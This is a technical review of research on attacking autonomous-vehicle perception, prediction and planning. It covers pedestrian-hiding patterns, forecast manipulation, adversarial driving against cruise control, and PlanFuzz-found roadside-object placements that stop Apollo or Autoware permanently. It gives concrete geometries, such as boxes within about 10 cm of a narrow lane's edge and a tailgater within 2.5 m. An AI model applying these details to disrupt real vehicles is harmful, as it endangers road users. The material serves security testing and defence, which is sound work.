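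The outcome also depends on how hard the car can brake. Stopping from 35 mph in 20 m takes about 6 m/s², which Wang and colleagues use as the maximum deceleration. When they reduced this limit to 3.4 m/s², the original FTE pattern caused violations in 20% of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and in 50% with those of an older version of Autoware. A car that brakes gently has to start braking farther from the sign, where the sign is easier to hide. The simulated car also had no map of stop signs, which would have shown where to stop even if the camera missed the sign.

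Later modules protected pedestrians much less. The group tested an existing T-shirt pattern that hides its wearer from a detector. With the original pattern, the car hit the pedestrian in about 47% of runs, averaged over three detectors and three speeds. A redesigned pattern raised the average to 82%. With YOLO v2, the original shirt hid the pedestrian in 86% of frames between 15 m and 20 m, so the detector often missed the pedestrian when the car needed to start braking. The collision table compares only the two patterned shirts, so it does not show how often the car would have hit someone in ordinary clothes.

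### How errors fade or grow between modules

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, studied the same question across 121 papers on sensor attacks against cars, ground robots and drones. The first author, Qingzhao Zhang, also led the 2022 study of trajectory prediction. For each attack, two experts separately drew a graph linking an error in one module to the errors it could cause in the next, then settled their differences. Each link has conditions, such as how precisely the attacker controls the error, whether it persists from frame to frame, and how close to the car it takes effect. The graphs are therefore expert judgements of which routes to a crash are possible, and give no probabilities.

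The review found that researchers had rarely tested attacks against sensor fusion, one of the main obstacles to an attack. Sensor fusion combines data from several kinds of sensor, so if an attack removes an object from the lidar data, the camera may still show it. Of 59 attacks on object detection or on the car's estimate of its own position, the original researchers had tested only four against fused sensors.

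But later modules can also make an error worse. In lidar spoofing, for example, an attacker fires laser pulses at the sensor to create a false object. With modern sensors, it is difficult to create a false car less than 5 m ahead, close enough to trigger hard braking at once. An attacker could more easily create a moving car at medium range. The tracker would bridge any frames in which the false car disappeared. The predictor would then extend the false car's motion across the ego vehicle's path, and the planner would brake for a predicted collision several seconds away.

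According to Zhang, Luo and colleagues, an attack on prediction can cause hard braking only if the misleading motion persists consistently from frame to frame and the false forecast concerns a vehicle close enough to conflict with the ego vehicle's plan. As evidence that this is difficult, they cite the 2022 result that misleading a series of six forecasts is substantially harder than misleading one.

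### Prediction attacks with a planner attached

Cao and colleagues connected the predictors misled by AdvDO to two planners and recorded the outcomes in 150 nuScenes scenes. The first planner is rule-based and keeps to the centre of its lane, so it cannot swerve. The second planner samples possible paths along the road and then uses model-predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises a short sequence of controls on a model of the vehicle as the vehicle moves. This planner can steer around an obstacle, but it can also steer off the road.

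The open-loop test used one six-second plan, and the closed-loop test a new plan every half second.

| Planner and outcome | One six-second plan | New plan every 0.5 s |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, collisions | 26 (17%) | 12 (8%) |
| MPC, collisions | 10 (7%) | 7 (5%) |
| MPC, left the road | 43 (29%) | 23 (15%) |

Replanning limits how long the car acts on a bad forecast. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and a false forecast makes the planner brake at 4 m/s². If a correct forecast replaces it after half a second, the car has lost 2 m/s and is half a metre behind where it would have been. If the car keeps to the same plan for three seconds, it loses 12 m/s and falls 18 m behind. The lost distance grows with the square of the braking time, so an early correction prevents most of it. Replanning also limits steering errors, because a car that has only begun to drift can return to its lane.

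Replanning helps less when the attack hides real danger. If a false forecast hides a car that is cutting in, a correct forecast a second later does not restore the distance the ego vehicle has already covered. An attacker can also try to keep the forecasts wrong. In the closed-loop test, Cao and colleagues computed a path that misled six consecutive forecasts, whereas the open-loop attack had to mislead only one. Some of the fall from 26 collisions to 12 therefore comes from replanning, but some may come from the greater difficulty of misleading six forecasts. Running the same attack path against both versions of the planner would have separated the two effects. The fall from ten collisions to seven is weak evidence, because a difference of three scenes in 150 could be due to chance.

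Neither the main results nor the appendix gives a baseline for how often these planners crashed or left the road without an attack. The MPC planner was a simple one that the group built for the study, and it may have left the road in some scenes even then. The 43 and 23 cases are therefore upper limits on what the attack caused in these tests.

The other vehicles replayed their recorded paths in both tests. This can overstate the danger: if the ego vehicle stopped for an imaginary hazard, the car behind drove on as recorded, whereas a real driver might have braked in time. One of the illustrated collisions is a rear-end crash of this kind. Replay can also understate the danger, because the attacker's car could not adjust to the ego vehicle's actions and no other driver could make a mistake in response. The attacker also had the advantage of full knowledge of the predictor and the recorded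 future. Even so, more than nine in ten closed-loop scenes ended without a collision with each planner.

### Braking for a lane change that never happened

In the false lane change found by Zhang and colleagues in 2022, an average leftward deviation of 1.27 m in the forecast led the planner to command braking at 12 m/s². The deviation affects braking through the distance to the point where the paths appear to cross, because a car stopping from speed v within distance d must decelerate at v² / (2d). At 15 m/s, stopping in 19 m takes about 6 m/s², and stopping in 9.4 m takes 12 m/s².

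Halving the available stopping distance doubles the required deceleration, so braking is not proportional to the forecast error. Retraining the predictor to resist adversarial paths reduced the deviation in the same scene by 28%, to 0.91 m. The forecast still crossed the ego vehicle's path, but the required deceleration halved, to 6 m/s².

No ordinary car could brake at 12 m/s², as the original plan requires. On a level road, braking deceleration cannot exceed the coefficient of friction between tyre and road times gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²), so braking at 12 m/s² requires a coefficient of 1.22. Ordinary tyres have a coefficient of roughly 0.8 to 1 on dry asphalt, which limits a real car to about 8 to 10 m/s², and much less on a wet road. The car would overshoot the planned stopping point, but that would not matter here because the neighbouring car never moves across and the danger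 is of being hit from behind.

The danger depends partly on how long the error lasts. In this scene, the false forecast crossed the ego vehicle's path at three consecutive time steps, half a second apart. A car that braked at 6 m/s² throughout those 1.5 seconds would lose 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. Suppose it started at 15 m/s, with another car 15 m behind at the same speed. If the second driver took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked equally hard until the speeds matched, the gap would shrink by 13.5 m, leaving 1.5 m between the cars. With a starting gap of 12 m, they would collide. These are rough estimates, because the group applied Apollo's planning logic to recorded positions and did not let the ego vehicle slow down. If it had slowed, the crossing point would have moved relative to the car and the next plan would have differed.

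The group also found a scene in which the attacker appears to brake. A car about 10 m ahead of the ego vehicle stayed on its route but varied its speed slightly. The average backward deviation of the forecast rose from 0.22 m to 2.99 m, and at one time step the predicted path was half as long as before. The planning logic then slowed the ego vehicle. A driver behind a car whose speed fluctuates may also slow down, so this response is less clearly a fault than braking for a car that stays in its own lane.

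Zhang and colleagues reproduced a false lane change against Apollo 6.0 in the LGSVL simulator (an earlier name for SVL). This is stronger evidence than the calculation on recorded data, because the attack affected a full driving system that was replanning as it drove. But it is a single demonstration, and they give no figures for how hard or how long the car braked, or for how many attempts failed.

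### A sudden stop from altered data

In *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024) reported a larger effect on planning, from an attack that nobody could carry out just by driving. They changed the inputs to Trajectron++ and AgentFormer, as an attacker might after compromising a sensor or a message between vehicles. They altered one type of input at a time, by up to half its range in the data, and measured how much ADE rose.

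Both predictors were by far the most sensitive to the latest position and velocity, largely because of their design. Trajectron++ calculates future motion starting from the current state, while AgentFormer uses that state to place its forecast on the map. If a car's reported position is 40 m off, the forecast begins in the wrong place. When the group protected the starting state in Trajectron++, the median rise in error was similar for altered histories (83.4%) and altered map images (85.5%).

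They then took a recorded scene in which the ego vehicle follows another car, and used Trajectron++ with a simple planner. At each step, the planner chose positions as close as possible to a goal while staying on the road, keeping at least 15 m from the other car's predicted position, and moving no farther than a set distance between steps. An altered map image raised the forecast's ADE from 1.97 m to 26.52 m. The predicted positions of the car ahead bunched together, and the new plan held the ego vehicle at its starting point for three steps, although the vehicle had been travelling at about 17.6 m/s. Setting the other car's latest velocity to zero had a similar effect.

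The planner caps how far the car may move between steps but does not limit braking, so the car can go from 17.6 m/s to a standstill at once. The result therefore does not show what a real vehicle would do. The map change that the study describes as undetectable altered each value by 0.025, on a scale with a range of 1, and raised Trajectron++'s error in one scene from 1.34 m to 4.79 m. The change that stopped the car had a size of 20, which is 800 times larger and far outside the normal range of the image. Gibson and colleagues did not report testing the smaller change with the planner. The experiment supports the claim that a planner that treats a forecast as fact has no protection when the forecast is badly wrong, but it does not show that a subtle change to a map can stop a car.

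### Crashes that need no false forecast

An attacker can also cause trouble by driving in ways that the car perceives correctly but handles badly. Ortiz Barbosa, Burbano and colleagues (2025), in *D4+*, searched for such manoeuvres against adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set distance from the car ahead. The system in their study had no trajectory predictor. When following another car, it set its acceleration from the present gap and speeds:

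a = K_p · (gap − desired gap) + K_v · (speed of car ahead − own speed)

The constants K_p and K_v determined how strongly the car reacted to each difference. If the gap was large enough, it returned to a fixed cruising speed instead.

In the CARLA driving simulator, the attacker led three such cars along a straight motorway where heavy traffic ruled out changing lanes. The attacker wanted two of the following cars to collide without being hit from behind. The group wrote this goal in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen eventually or hold at all times. A simulated run then receives a score equal to the smaller of two numbers:

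- the largest value, over the whole run and both pairs of following cars, of the safe distance minus the actual distance between them
- the smallest value, over the whole run, of the attacker's distance to the first follower minus the safe distance

The score is positive only if the following cars come too close to each other and the attacker stays clear. It also measures how close a failed run came to succeeding, which helps the search improve.

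In one version the attacker followed a fixed pattern, such as two periods of braking or acceleration, and the search chose their timing and strength. In the other, the search could choose any throttle or brake setting every six seconds and joined the settings with a smooth curve. The group used two search methods. Bayesian optimisation builds a statistical model of the score from earlier runs and uses it to choose the next manoeuvre. The cross-entropy method draws manoeuvres from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards those that cause failures.

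The fixed patterns produced between 169 and 246 crashes for each combination of pattern and search method. With free choice of throttle and brake, Bayesian optimisation found 1,594 crashes when the cars started from rest and 1,840 when they started at cruising speed. These counts are mainly useful for showing which manoeuvres work and at what distances. They are a poor guide to how often such crashes would happen, because the search concentrates on manoeuvres that have already come close to succeeding.

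At cruising speed, the attacker typically accelerated for up to 20 seconds to open a gap, braked hard at about 30 seconds, accelerated again, and braked once more if there had been no crash. The cars behind sped up to close the gap and then had to slow down together. In the fixed-pattern attacks, the speed difference at impact averaged between 6 and 9 km/h, with a maximum of 25 km/h.

Most fixed-pattern crashes happened when the cars aimed to stay 5 m to 7 m apart. At shorter distances, the attacker itself was usually hit. With a 2 m gap and one sustained period of braking, for example, the first follower hit the attacker in all 100 trials for each search method. At 14 m or more, the fixed patterns caused no crashes.

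### Controller fault or unavoidable crash?

These distances are very short for a motorway. At 20 m/s, the common advice to leave two seconds would mean a 40 m gap. If the car ahead brakes as hard as possible and the follower can brake equally hard, the follower must start braking within 0.35 seconds to avoid a collision from 7 m behind, or within 0.7 seconds from 14 m. A crash at 7 m may therefore reflect a decision to drive too close, and no change to the braking response could reliably prevent it.

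Ortiz Barbosa and colleagues do not test whether a better controller would have prevented the crash between the cars behind the attacker. They require the attacker to escape unharmed, but this only excludes manoeuvres that get the attacker rear-ended. Their comparison of following distances comes closest to such a test. They suggest a gap of at least 11 m for the conditions they tested, and controllers that increase the gap with speed.

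The pattern of crashes gives some reason to blame the controller. In every successful attack, the first follower avoided the attacker's car, but another pair collided farther back. Between 37% and 54% of the fixed-pattern crashes involved the second and third followers. When each car tries to hold a fixed distance and reacts only to the car in front, a small disturbance can grow as it passes down the line, so a later car may have to brake harder than the first one did. A controller that took account of several cars ahead, or kept a longer gap at higher speeds, might not amplify the disturbance.

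The group could have checked which crashes were avoidable by rerunning each manoeuvre with a reference driver that brakes at the vehicle's limit after a stated reaction time. Any crash this driver avoided would suggest a controller fault, while the rest would suggest that the following distance was too short or that no driver could have handled the manoeuvre. Cao and colleagues' collision counts need the same check, as well as a run without an attack. The false lane change is easier to judge because the neighbouring car stayed in its lane and the road ahead was clear.

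## Testing planner code: roadside objects that stop a car

A planner is most clearly at fault when it stops the car even though the lane ahead is empty and its data about every nearby object is correct. In 2022, Wan and colleagues looked for such cases with PlanFuzz, a tool that runs a planner's code on large numbers of generated scenes. Programmers normally use this kind of testing, called fuzzing, to find inputs that crash a program, but PlanFuzz is designed to find bad driving decisions. The tested planners consisted of hand-written rules, so the group could trace each bad decision to particular lines of code.

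### The attacker and the goal

Wan and colleagues define semantic denial of service as changing a normal driving decision into an overly cautious one, so that the car fails to complete its journey or performs much worse on it. The software keeps running, so a monitor that checks only whether it has crashed or hung would not detect the attack.

The attacker may use only ordinary objects and road users who follow basic traffic rules. Blocking the road does not count. Any driver would stop for a box in the middle of a lane, so stopping for one reveals no flaw in the planner.

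For an attacker who wants to stop a robotaxi, a box beside the lane has some advantages over one in the lane, because human drivers pass it without trouble and nobody has a reason to move it. The group suggests that the attacker might be a rival company trying to disrupt a competitor's service, or someone with a political or financial motive. These motives are speculative, but roadside bins and bicycles could trigger the same flaws by chance.

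The group expected planners to be overly cautious because a single fatal crash can hurt a developer far more than many unnecessary stops. Ziwen Wan, the lead author, told UCI News that planners are understandably very cautious, but that too much caution can turn a car into a traffic obstruction "or worse".

### An empty lane that counts as blocked

One of the flaws is in the part of Apollo 5.0 that checks whether the current lane has room for the car. In simplified form, the code does the following at each point along the road:

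1. It takes the left and right lane boundaries as the limits of the drivable space.
2. For each static object on the left, it adds a 0.4 m safety buffer to the object's inner edge. If the result lies further into the lane than the current left limit, it becomes the new limit.
3. It does the same for objects on the right.
4. If the remaining space is narrower than the car, which is 2.11 m wide by default, it marks the path as blocked.

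The narrowest urban lanes in American road guidance are 2.7 m wide. If a box stands just outside each boundary of such a lane, the buffer around each box extends 0.4 m into the lane, leaving 2.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 1.9 m of drivable space. That is 21 cm less than the car needs, so the planner treats the empty lane as blocked. On a single-lane road, the car stops and does not start again.

In general, for a lane of width W, a buffer of width B and a car of width C, two objects at the lane's edges block it when

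W − 2B < C

The largest buffer that still lets the car through is therefore (W − C) / 2, which for this lane is (2.7 − 2.11) / 2 = 0.295 m. With Apollo's 0.4 m buffer, the flaw affects lanes narrower than 2.11 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.91 m. A single box would not stop the car even in the 2.7 m lane, because it leaves 2.3 m and the car needs only 2.11 m.

The boxes can also be slightly outside the lane. If each is a distance g outside its boundary, only B − g of the buffer extends into the lane, and the lane counts as blocked when g < B − (W − C) / 2. In the 2.7 m lane, the boxes must be within about 10 cm of the boundary to block Apollo. They do not have to be directly opposite each other, since Apollo 6.0 would still stop for boxes up to 5 m apart along the road.

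Autoware had a similar flaw in different code. Its planner drew a set of parallel candidate paths and rejected any that passed too close to an object up to 35 m ahead. The minimum distance was half the car's width plus a buffer of 1.2 m. If it rejected every path, the car stopped. Assuming that the candidate paths cover the lane closely, the same formula applies, and the larger buffer makes a great difference:

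| Lane width | Space left by Apollo's 0.4 m buffers | Space left by Autoware's 1.2 m buffers | How far outside the lane the objects can stand and still stop Autoware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 m | 1.9 m | 0.3 m | 0.90 m |
| 3.0 m | 2.2 m | 0.6 m | 0.75 m |
| 3.5 m | 2.7 m | 1.1 m | 0.50 m |
| 3.6 m | 2.8 m | 1.2 m | 0.45 m |

These figures assume a 2.11 m car and, in the middle columns, objects touching the lane boundaries. Apollo's flaw could stop the car only in an unusually narrow lane, while Autoware's could do so in a 3.6 m motorway lane. Wan and colleagues give 4.35 m as the widest road on which the Autoware attack works. That limit fits a car about 1.95 m wide and would be 4.51 m for a 2.11 m car.

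### Deciding when a car should have kept going

An automated test needs a rule, called a test oracle, for deciding whether a run has failed. An oracle for collisions only has to check whether the car hit something, but an oracle for excess caution has to determine whether driving on would have been safe, and traffic law does not settle that for every scene.

Wan and colleagues solve this with planning invariants. Each invariant combines a driving situation, conditions on the surrounding objects, and the behaviour that the planner should maintain as long as every object meets its conditions. For a car following a lane, the invariant is

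every object meets the condition for its type → the car does not stop

A static object meets its condition if every corner of its outline lies outside the lane, that is, if |l| > W / 2, where l is the corner's sideways distance from the lane's centre line and W is the lane's width. A pedestrian must stay outside the lanes throughout the walk and must not head towards them. Another vehicle must either stay in a different lane or follow the ego vehicle at a safe distance without exceeding its speed.

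The group based these conditions on common driving norms, including those in California's driver handbook. It wrote invariants for eight situations: following a lane on single-lane and multi-lane roads, changing lanes, borrowing the oncoming lane to pass an obstruction, parking, and crossing intersections with traffic signals, with stop signs or with neither.

The group manually reviewed the results and found no false positives, meaning that every decision PlanFuzz reported did violate an invariant. Whether each decision was also unreasonable depends on the invariant. In the 2.7 m lane, the car would pass the boxes with 29.5 cm on either side, and a careful driver would probably slow down first, but the invariant does not specify a speed. It also treats a pedestrian standing beside a crossing as an object off the road, although a driver might reasonably wait a few seconds to see whether that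 person steps out. In both cases, stopping permanently is much harder to defend than stopping briefly.

### Generating lawful scenes and guiding the search

PlanFuzz starts from a recorded moment of simulated driving and adds objects within 80 m of the ego vehicle. It chooses their types, positions and sizes at random, then corrects any object that breaks an invariant's conditions. If a box overlaps the road, PlanFuzz moves it to the nearest point off the road. Finally, it gives pedestrians a walking speed of up to 1.4 m/s and vehicles the same speed as the ego vehicle.

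PlanFuzz improves the scenes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines the best candidates found so far. It treats each object as a gene that can change or pass from one scene to another. The correction step has to make each object's position lawful without undoing the alteration. If an alteration moves a box left into the lane, PlanFuzz moves it across the road to the left-hand verge rather than back to its old position. This keeps the box lawful and gives the search a new arrangement.

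The algorithm also needs a way to tell which scenes are promising. The planner's output is little help, because it stays "keep driving" until it changes to "stop". PlanFuzz therefore measures how close the code came to running the line that issues the stop. Before testing, a developer marks that line, and the tool traces every comparison in the program that can affect whether the code reaches it.

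The distance for a scene has the form

D = Σ c(p)·d(p) + k·Σ c(q)·d(q)

Here p stands for comparisons that directly control whether the code reaches the marked line, and q for those that affect it only through the values they help to calculate. The constant k gives the second group less weight. The term c counts the steps in the program between a comparison and the marked line. For a direct comparison, d is 1 if the code never reaches it, and otherwise

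d = [n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)] × (smallest difference in this run / largest difference so far in the search)

The "difference" is the gap between the two numbers the code compares. Here n₁ is the number of times the comparison led towards the stop, and n₂ is the number of times it led away.

In the Apollo lane, the planner compares the drivable space with the car's width to determine whether to stop. With no buffer in a 2.7 m lane, they differ by 0.59 m. If this is the largest difference so far, a box touching the left boundary reduces the space to 2.3 m, the difference to 0.19 m, and d to 0.19/0.59, or 0.32. Adding a second box 0.3 m outside the right boundary reduces the space to 2.2 m and d to 0.15. The planner would still keep driving in both scenes, but the search now favours moving the second box closer. When that box is 0.1 m from the boundary, the space is 2.0 m, the planner stops, and d is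 zero.

The method requires the source code and some manual work. An author who knew the planners well needed less than an hour and fewer than 50 lines of annotations for all the tests.

### Nine flaws in three planners

Wan and colleagues tested Apollo 3.0, Apollo 5.0 and the open planner in Autoware.AI 1.14.0. They found nine separate flaws, seven in both versions of Apollo and two in Autoware:

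| Planner | Situation | What the attacker adds | Result | Average time to find |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Following a lane | Objects beside a narrow lane | Permanent stop | 165 s |
| Apollo | Changing lanes | A car close behind | Lane change abandoned | 19 s |
| Apollo | Borrowing the oncoming lane | An object in front of the vehicle blocking the lane | Permanent stop | 16 s |
| Apollo | Borrowing the oncoming lane | Objects off the road | Permanent stop | 1 s |
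| Apollo | Traffic signal | A pedestrian standing near the crossing | Permanent stop | 47 s |
| Apollo | Traffic signal | A pedestrian leaving the crossing | Emergency stop, possibly permanent | 35 s |
| Apollo | Stop sign | Parked bicycles off the road | Permanent stop | 45 s |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Objects beside the lane | Permanent stop | 53 s |
| Autoware | Following a lane | Moving cars in other lanes | Emergency stop | 37 s |

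The paper's evaluation section reports 28,789 starting scenes, but its introduction reports 11,912. The larger number is more credible, because the counts for individual drives in the appendix add up to 28,880. The scenes are less varied than that number suggests, since they are successive moments from 40 driving tasks, each lasting less than 50 seconds. Two-thirds of the scenes come from Autoware, which the group tested only on lane following, so the lower number of flaws found in Autoware does not show that its planner was better.

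PlanFuzz took a mean of 46 seconds to discover a flaw. This figure comes from ten runs that started from scenes that had already led to the flaws, so it excludes the time needed to find a suitable starting scene.

In the same test, the group replaced parts of the tool to see which ones mattered. A random search without the distance measure still found all nine flaws, but took 208 seconds on average. Most of that increase came from the Apollo lane flaw, which needs two boxes in the right places and took 1,278 seconds to find instead of 165. For the median flaw, the random search took about twice as long. Without the step that makes objects satisfy the invariants, the average was 165 seconds. A generic fuzzer called Protobuf-mutator, which alters structured messages without using any information about roads, found none of the flaws in 24 hours.

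PlanFuzz cannot show that a planner has no further flaws. The search may stop too early, and the recorded drives may not include the road layout that a flaw requires. PlanFuzz found no flaws in parking or at intersections without signs or signals, but that is only weak evidence that the code for those situations is sound.

### The car behind that prevents a lane change

Before changing lanes, Apollo checks whether another vehicle occupies the target lane. It ignores a vehicle if all of it is more than 2.5 m to either side of that lane's centre. If a vehicle is within 2.5 m and close behind, the planner abandons the lane change.

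Suppose the lanes are 3.55 m wide and a 2.11 m wide car follows the ego vehicle in the middle of its lane. The follower's centre is 3.55 m from the centre of the target lane, so its nearer edge is 3.55 − 2.11 / 2 = 2.495 m away, 5 mm inside the 2.5 m threshold. The planner therefore counts the follower as occupying the target lane, although that lane extends only 1.775 m from its centre and the follower is 72 cm outside it.

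For a centred follower of this width, the flaw therefore appears in lanes up to 3.555 m wide. In a 3.6 m lane, the follower has to drive about 5 cm off centre to trigger it, which other drivers would hardly notice. Wan and colleagues simulated two drives with a following car. When the follower kept slightly to the right of its lane, Apollo changed lanes to the left. When the follower kept to the left, Apollo stayed in its lane until the intersection and missed its turn, although the target lane was empty.

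The attacker has to stay close. The group gives a following distance of up to 8 m, although the simplified code in the paper uses 4 m. At 15 m/s, a car covers 8 m in about half a second. Following that closely is tailgating, which is hard to reconcile with lawful driving or with the invariant's requirement of a safe following distance. The attack fits the stated limits better in slow city traffic, where the attacker could keep following and block each new attempt. In the worst case, the car might never reach its destination.

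### Parked bicycles, pedestrians and queues

At a four-way stop, vehicles leave in the order they arrived. Apollo keeps a list of vehicles and bicycles that arrived before it and waits for them to go. To decide whether an object belongs on the list, it looks for a lane within 5 m of the object, then checks whether that lane has a stop sign and whether the object is near the stop line.

For a 3.6 m lane, the 5 m limit includes bicycles up to 3.2 m outside the lane's edge. Apollo also does not check whether a bicycle has a rider, so one locked to a railing can be added to the list, and the car then waits for it to leave. Apollo has a timeout for this, but it works only when a single object remains on the list, so two parked bicycles are enough to prevent it from working. In the simulator, the car crossed the intersection when the bicycles were absent and stopped permanently when they were present.

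A similar problem occurs when a stationary vehicle blocks the lane and Apollo has to pass it on the wrong side of the road. The planner first checks whether the vehicle is part of a traffic queue, which it should not overtake. It treats the vehicle as queued if another object is in front of it and at least partly in line with it. An attacker could place a box in front of a lorry that is unloading, and Apollo would wait behind the lorry as if it were in a queue.

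At crossings with traffic signals, Apollo treats a pedestrian as approaching if the angle between their walking direction and the direction from them to the car is less than 90 degrees. Someone who has finished crossing and is walking along the pavement beside the car's lane can meet this test while moving away from the crossing, and the planner may then brake hard. The pedestrian eventually leaves, but Wan and colleagues suggest, without having tested it, that an attacker could use several small robots in turn, because Apollo treats unidentified moving objects as pedestrians.

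### Simulated drives and a recorded one

PlanFuzz runs only the planner. To see whether the stops would occur in a complete system, the group tested three of the nine flaws in the LGSVL simulator with perception, localisation and control also active. These were the lane-change and stop-sign flaws in Apollo and the flaw involving objects beside the lane in Autoware. The group repeated each test more than ten times.

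In the Autoware case, the car began to slow as soon as it detected the two cardboard boxes and stopped about 10 m before them. It was still there half an hour later, and the group confirmed from the code that it would not move again. There is less evidence for the other six flaws, including the one involving Apollo's 2.7 m lane, because the group did not report testing them in a complete system.

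The group also recorded data with a real car, a Lincoln MKZ fitted with a lidar and positioning equipment. They marked out a 3.5 m lane in a car park, placed a cardboard box and a rubbish bin beside it, and drove the car along it manually. They then ran Autoware's lidar detection, tracking and planning modules on the recording. The perception modules detected both objects correctly in every frame, and the planner output a stop decision in every frame. This agrees with the formula, since two 1.2 m buffers leave only 1.1 m of the lane.

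The recording shows that ordinary lidar data can trigger the flaw, so the flaw does not depend on perfect scene data from a simulator. But the test covered only one flaw at one site, and it was open-loop, meaning Autoware never controlled the car. The recording therefore cannot show how hard a real car would have braked or how close to the objects it would have stopped.

During the search, PlanFuzz gave the planner the true position, size and type of every object, so none of the nine flaws depends on a perception error.

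### Why a smaller buffer is not a simple fix

Only one of the nine flaws looks like a programming mistake. When Apollo checks whether to borrow the oncoming lane, it calculates how much of its view each object blocks. The code does not reset a variable between objects, so it can use one object's edge in the calculation for another. Two small boxes off the road can then appear to block most of the view. The developers' comments describe a separate check for each object, so resetting the variable should fix the problem.

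Wan and colleagues attribute the other eight to cautious design. Three result from fixed buffers around static objects or moving cars, and five from the rules Apollo uses to judge what other road users intend. In these cases the code works as its developers wrote it, but the distances they chose as safe (0.4 m, 2.5 m or 5 m) are too large for some ordinary roads. Cautious design is not always clearly distinct from error, since a rule that waits for a riderless bicycle could also be called a design error.

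Changing these values could make the car less safe. A buffer allows for errors in the detected position of an object, the car's estimate of its own position, and how closely the car follows its planned path. In the 2.7 m lane, a centred car has 29.5 cm of clearance on each side. If the detector places a box 15 cm too far from the lane, the car's position estimate is off by 10 cm, and the car drifts 5 cm from its path, these errors add up to 30 cm and the car touches the box. A 0.4 m buffer keeps the car out of such a narrow gap, while a 0.29 m buffer lets it through and is safe only if the errors are smaller.

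The group suggested a margin that changes with speed, since a slow car needs less room. A hypothetical buffer of 0.2 m plus 0.02 m for each metre per second of speed would be 0.4 m at 10 m/s, but below 4.75 m/s (17 km/h) it would be small enough for the car to pass through the 2.7 m lane. An attacker could then slow the car but not stop it. The right numbers would depend on the size of the car, the accuracy of its sensors and the road, and the group left designing the margin to future work. It also proposed detecting suspicious arrangements, such as objects on both sides of a narrow lane, but bins put out for collection could form the same arrangement.

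The Baidu patent application *Lane Boundary and Vehicle Speed Based Nudge Decision* (Zhu, 2022) similarly proposes setting the space for passing an obstacle according to the lane configuration and the car's speed and width. The application, published in February 2022, does not show that Apollo uses the method.

### Current software and later tests

These results are for old software. The group confirmed that all the flaws found in Apollo 5.0 were also in 6.0, then the latest version. Nobody appears to have published a retest of the nine flaws in current versions of Apollo or Autoware, so it is unclear which remain.

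Autoware has changed considerably. The Autoware Foundation's *Avoidance module for static objects* describes a separate module that now filters objects by several conditions and checks whether avoiding them is necessary and feasible. The Autoware Foundation's *autoware obstacle cruise planner* lists sideways margins as adjustable settings, so a car's developer can choose a suitable margin but can also choose a bad one. A new test is needed to show whether the 1.2 m result applies to these newer modules.

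Roadside objects can also stop a car by confusing its perception. In *Natural Adversaries*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested Apollo 7.0 with TrashFuzz, a tool that arranges bins, benches, trees and similar objects in a simulator. The arrangements had to follow official guidelines for street furniture and planting, as well as waste companies' rules for bins, which is much stricter than just keeping objects off the road. When the group placed objects at random, 56% of scenes with one object followed all the rules, but only 1.6% of scenes with seven did.

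TrashFuzz scores each run by how close the car came to breaking a traffic law and keeps changing the object that affects the score most. It made Apollo violate 15 of 24 testable laws. In most violations the car hesitated or failed to proceed, although in one scene an arrangement of bins led Apollo to read a red light as green. Sun and colleagues attribute the violations to perception. Apollo might, for example, classify a bin as a pedestrian and wait for it to cross.

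A car that stops beside some bins could therefore have a fault in either its perception or its planner. To find out which, a tester could rerun the scene and give the planner the true list of objects. If the car still stopped, the planner would be at fault, as in the PlanFuzz cases; otherwise, perception would be the more likely cause. A smaller buffer would do little to help if the car had stopped because the system predicted that a bin would cross the road.

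Automated cars can also stop one another. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for deadlocks, in which each car waits for another and none can move. For example, a car going straight may stop to let an oncoming car turn left, while the oncoming car stops to let the first one pass. The tool records that car A is waiting for car B if A has stopped and the path it was following conflicts with B's predicted path. If these waits form a closed loop, the cars are deadlocked.

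This test oracle avoids some of the difficulty with planning invariants, because cars that wait for one another in a circle cannot all be right to wait, while a single car stopped beside a crossing may have a good reason. The tool works without access to the planner's code. In the CARLA simulator, Cheng and colleagues tested a learned driving system called Roach and a modular one called OpenCDA, whose cars can talk to each other. Their search found 188.2 deadlocks, evidently an average over repeated runs, compared with 58.8 for the best alternative method.

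The review *From Research to Practice* (2026) asked practitioners about research on testing. They considered deadlocks less critical than collisions and not a current priority, but expected the testing method to become more relevant where many automated cars share the road. Stalled robotaxis have already disrupted traffic, but outsiders cannot inspect their planners for rules like Apollo's.

Ordinary code checking is unlikely to find the eight design flaws. *LLMSec-AV* (Haque, Dasgupta and Rahman, September 2026) used large language models to look for security weaknesses in Autoware. The models found up to 76% of 46 known weakness locations, while three of four conventional analysers found none and the fourth found one. But the study's 18 classes of weakness cover faults such as unchecked values, timing errors and missing authentication, not excessive caution. A 0.4 m buffer is valid in the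 code and becomes a problem only in a lane less than 2.91 m wide, so a test has to include the road.

PlanFuzz would need changes to test newer planners that use neural networks, because its distance measure relies on comparisons in hand-written code. Wan and colleagues suggest using the network's gradient instead, as white-box attacks on predictors do. The invariants would not need to change, because they describe only the objects around the car and what the car should do.

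## Experiments on learned planners driven by camera images

Wan and colleagues could trace each unnecessary stop to particular lines of code because people had written the planners' rules. An end-to-end planner has no hand-written driving rules to trace. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, explain that the perception and planning stages of such a planner learn together and pass information as features, which are arrays of learned numbers. The early stages do not have to produce a list of objects.

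In a modular system, an altered camera image affects planning only if it changes the detector's output, for example by making a car in the next lane disappear or appear to move. The tracker then compares that output with earlier frames before passing it to the planner. In an end-to-end planner, the altered pixels can shift the features and change the chosen path directly, and no separate module checks whether the change is plausible.

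### Choosing from a fixed set of paths

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four planners that generate many possible trajectories and pick one. The planners work in four steps:

1. A network turns the images from the front, left and right cameras into a feature map, a grid of learned numbers that represents the surroundings from above.
2. The planner takes a fixed set of candidate trajectories.
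3. A scoring head, the last part of the network, uses the feature map to give each candidate a score.
4. The planner outputs the candidate with the highest score.

One of the four planners, DiffusionDrive, refines 20 typical paths before scoring them. The other three are versions of GTRS that choose from 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 stored paths. None of the four has a safety check after the scoring head.

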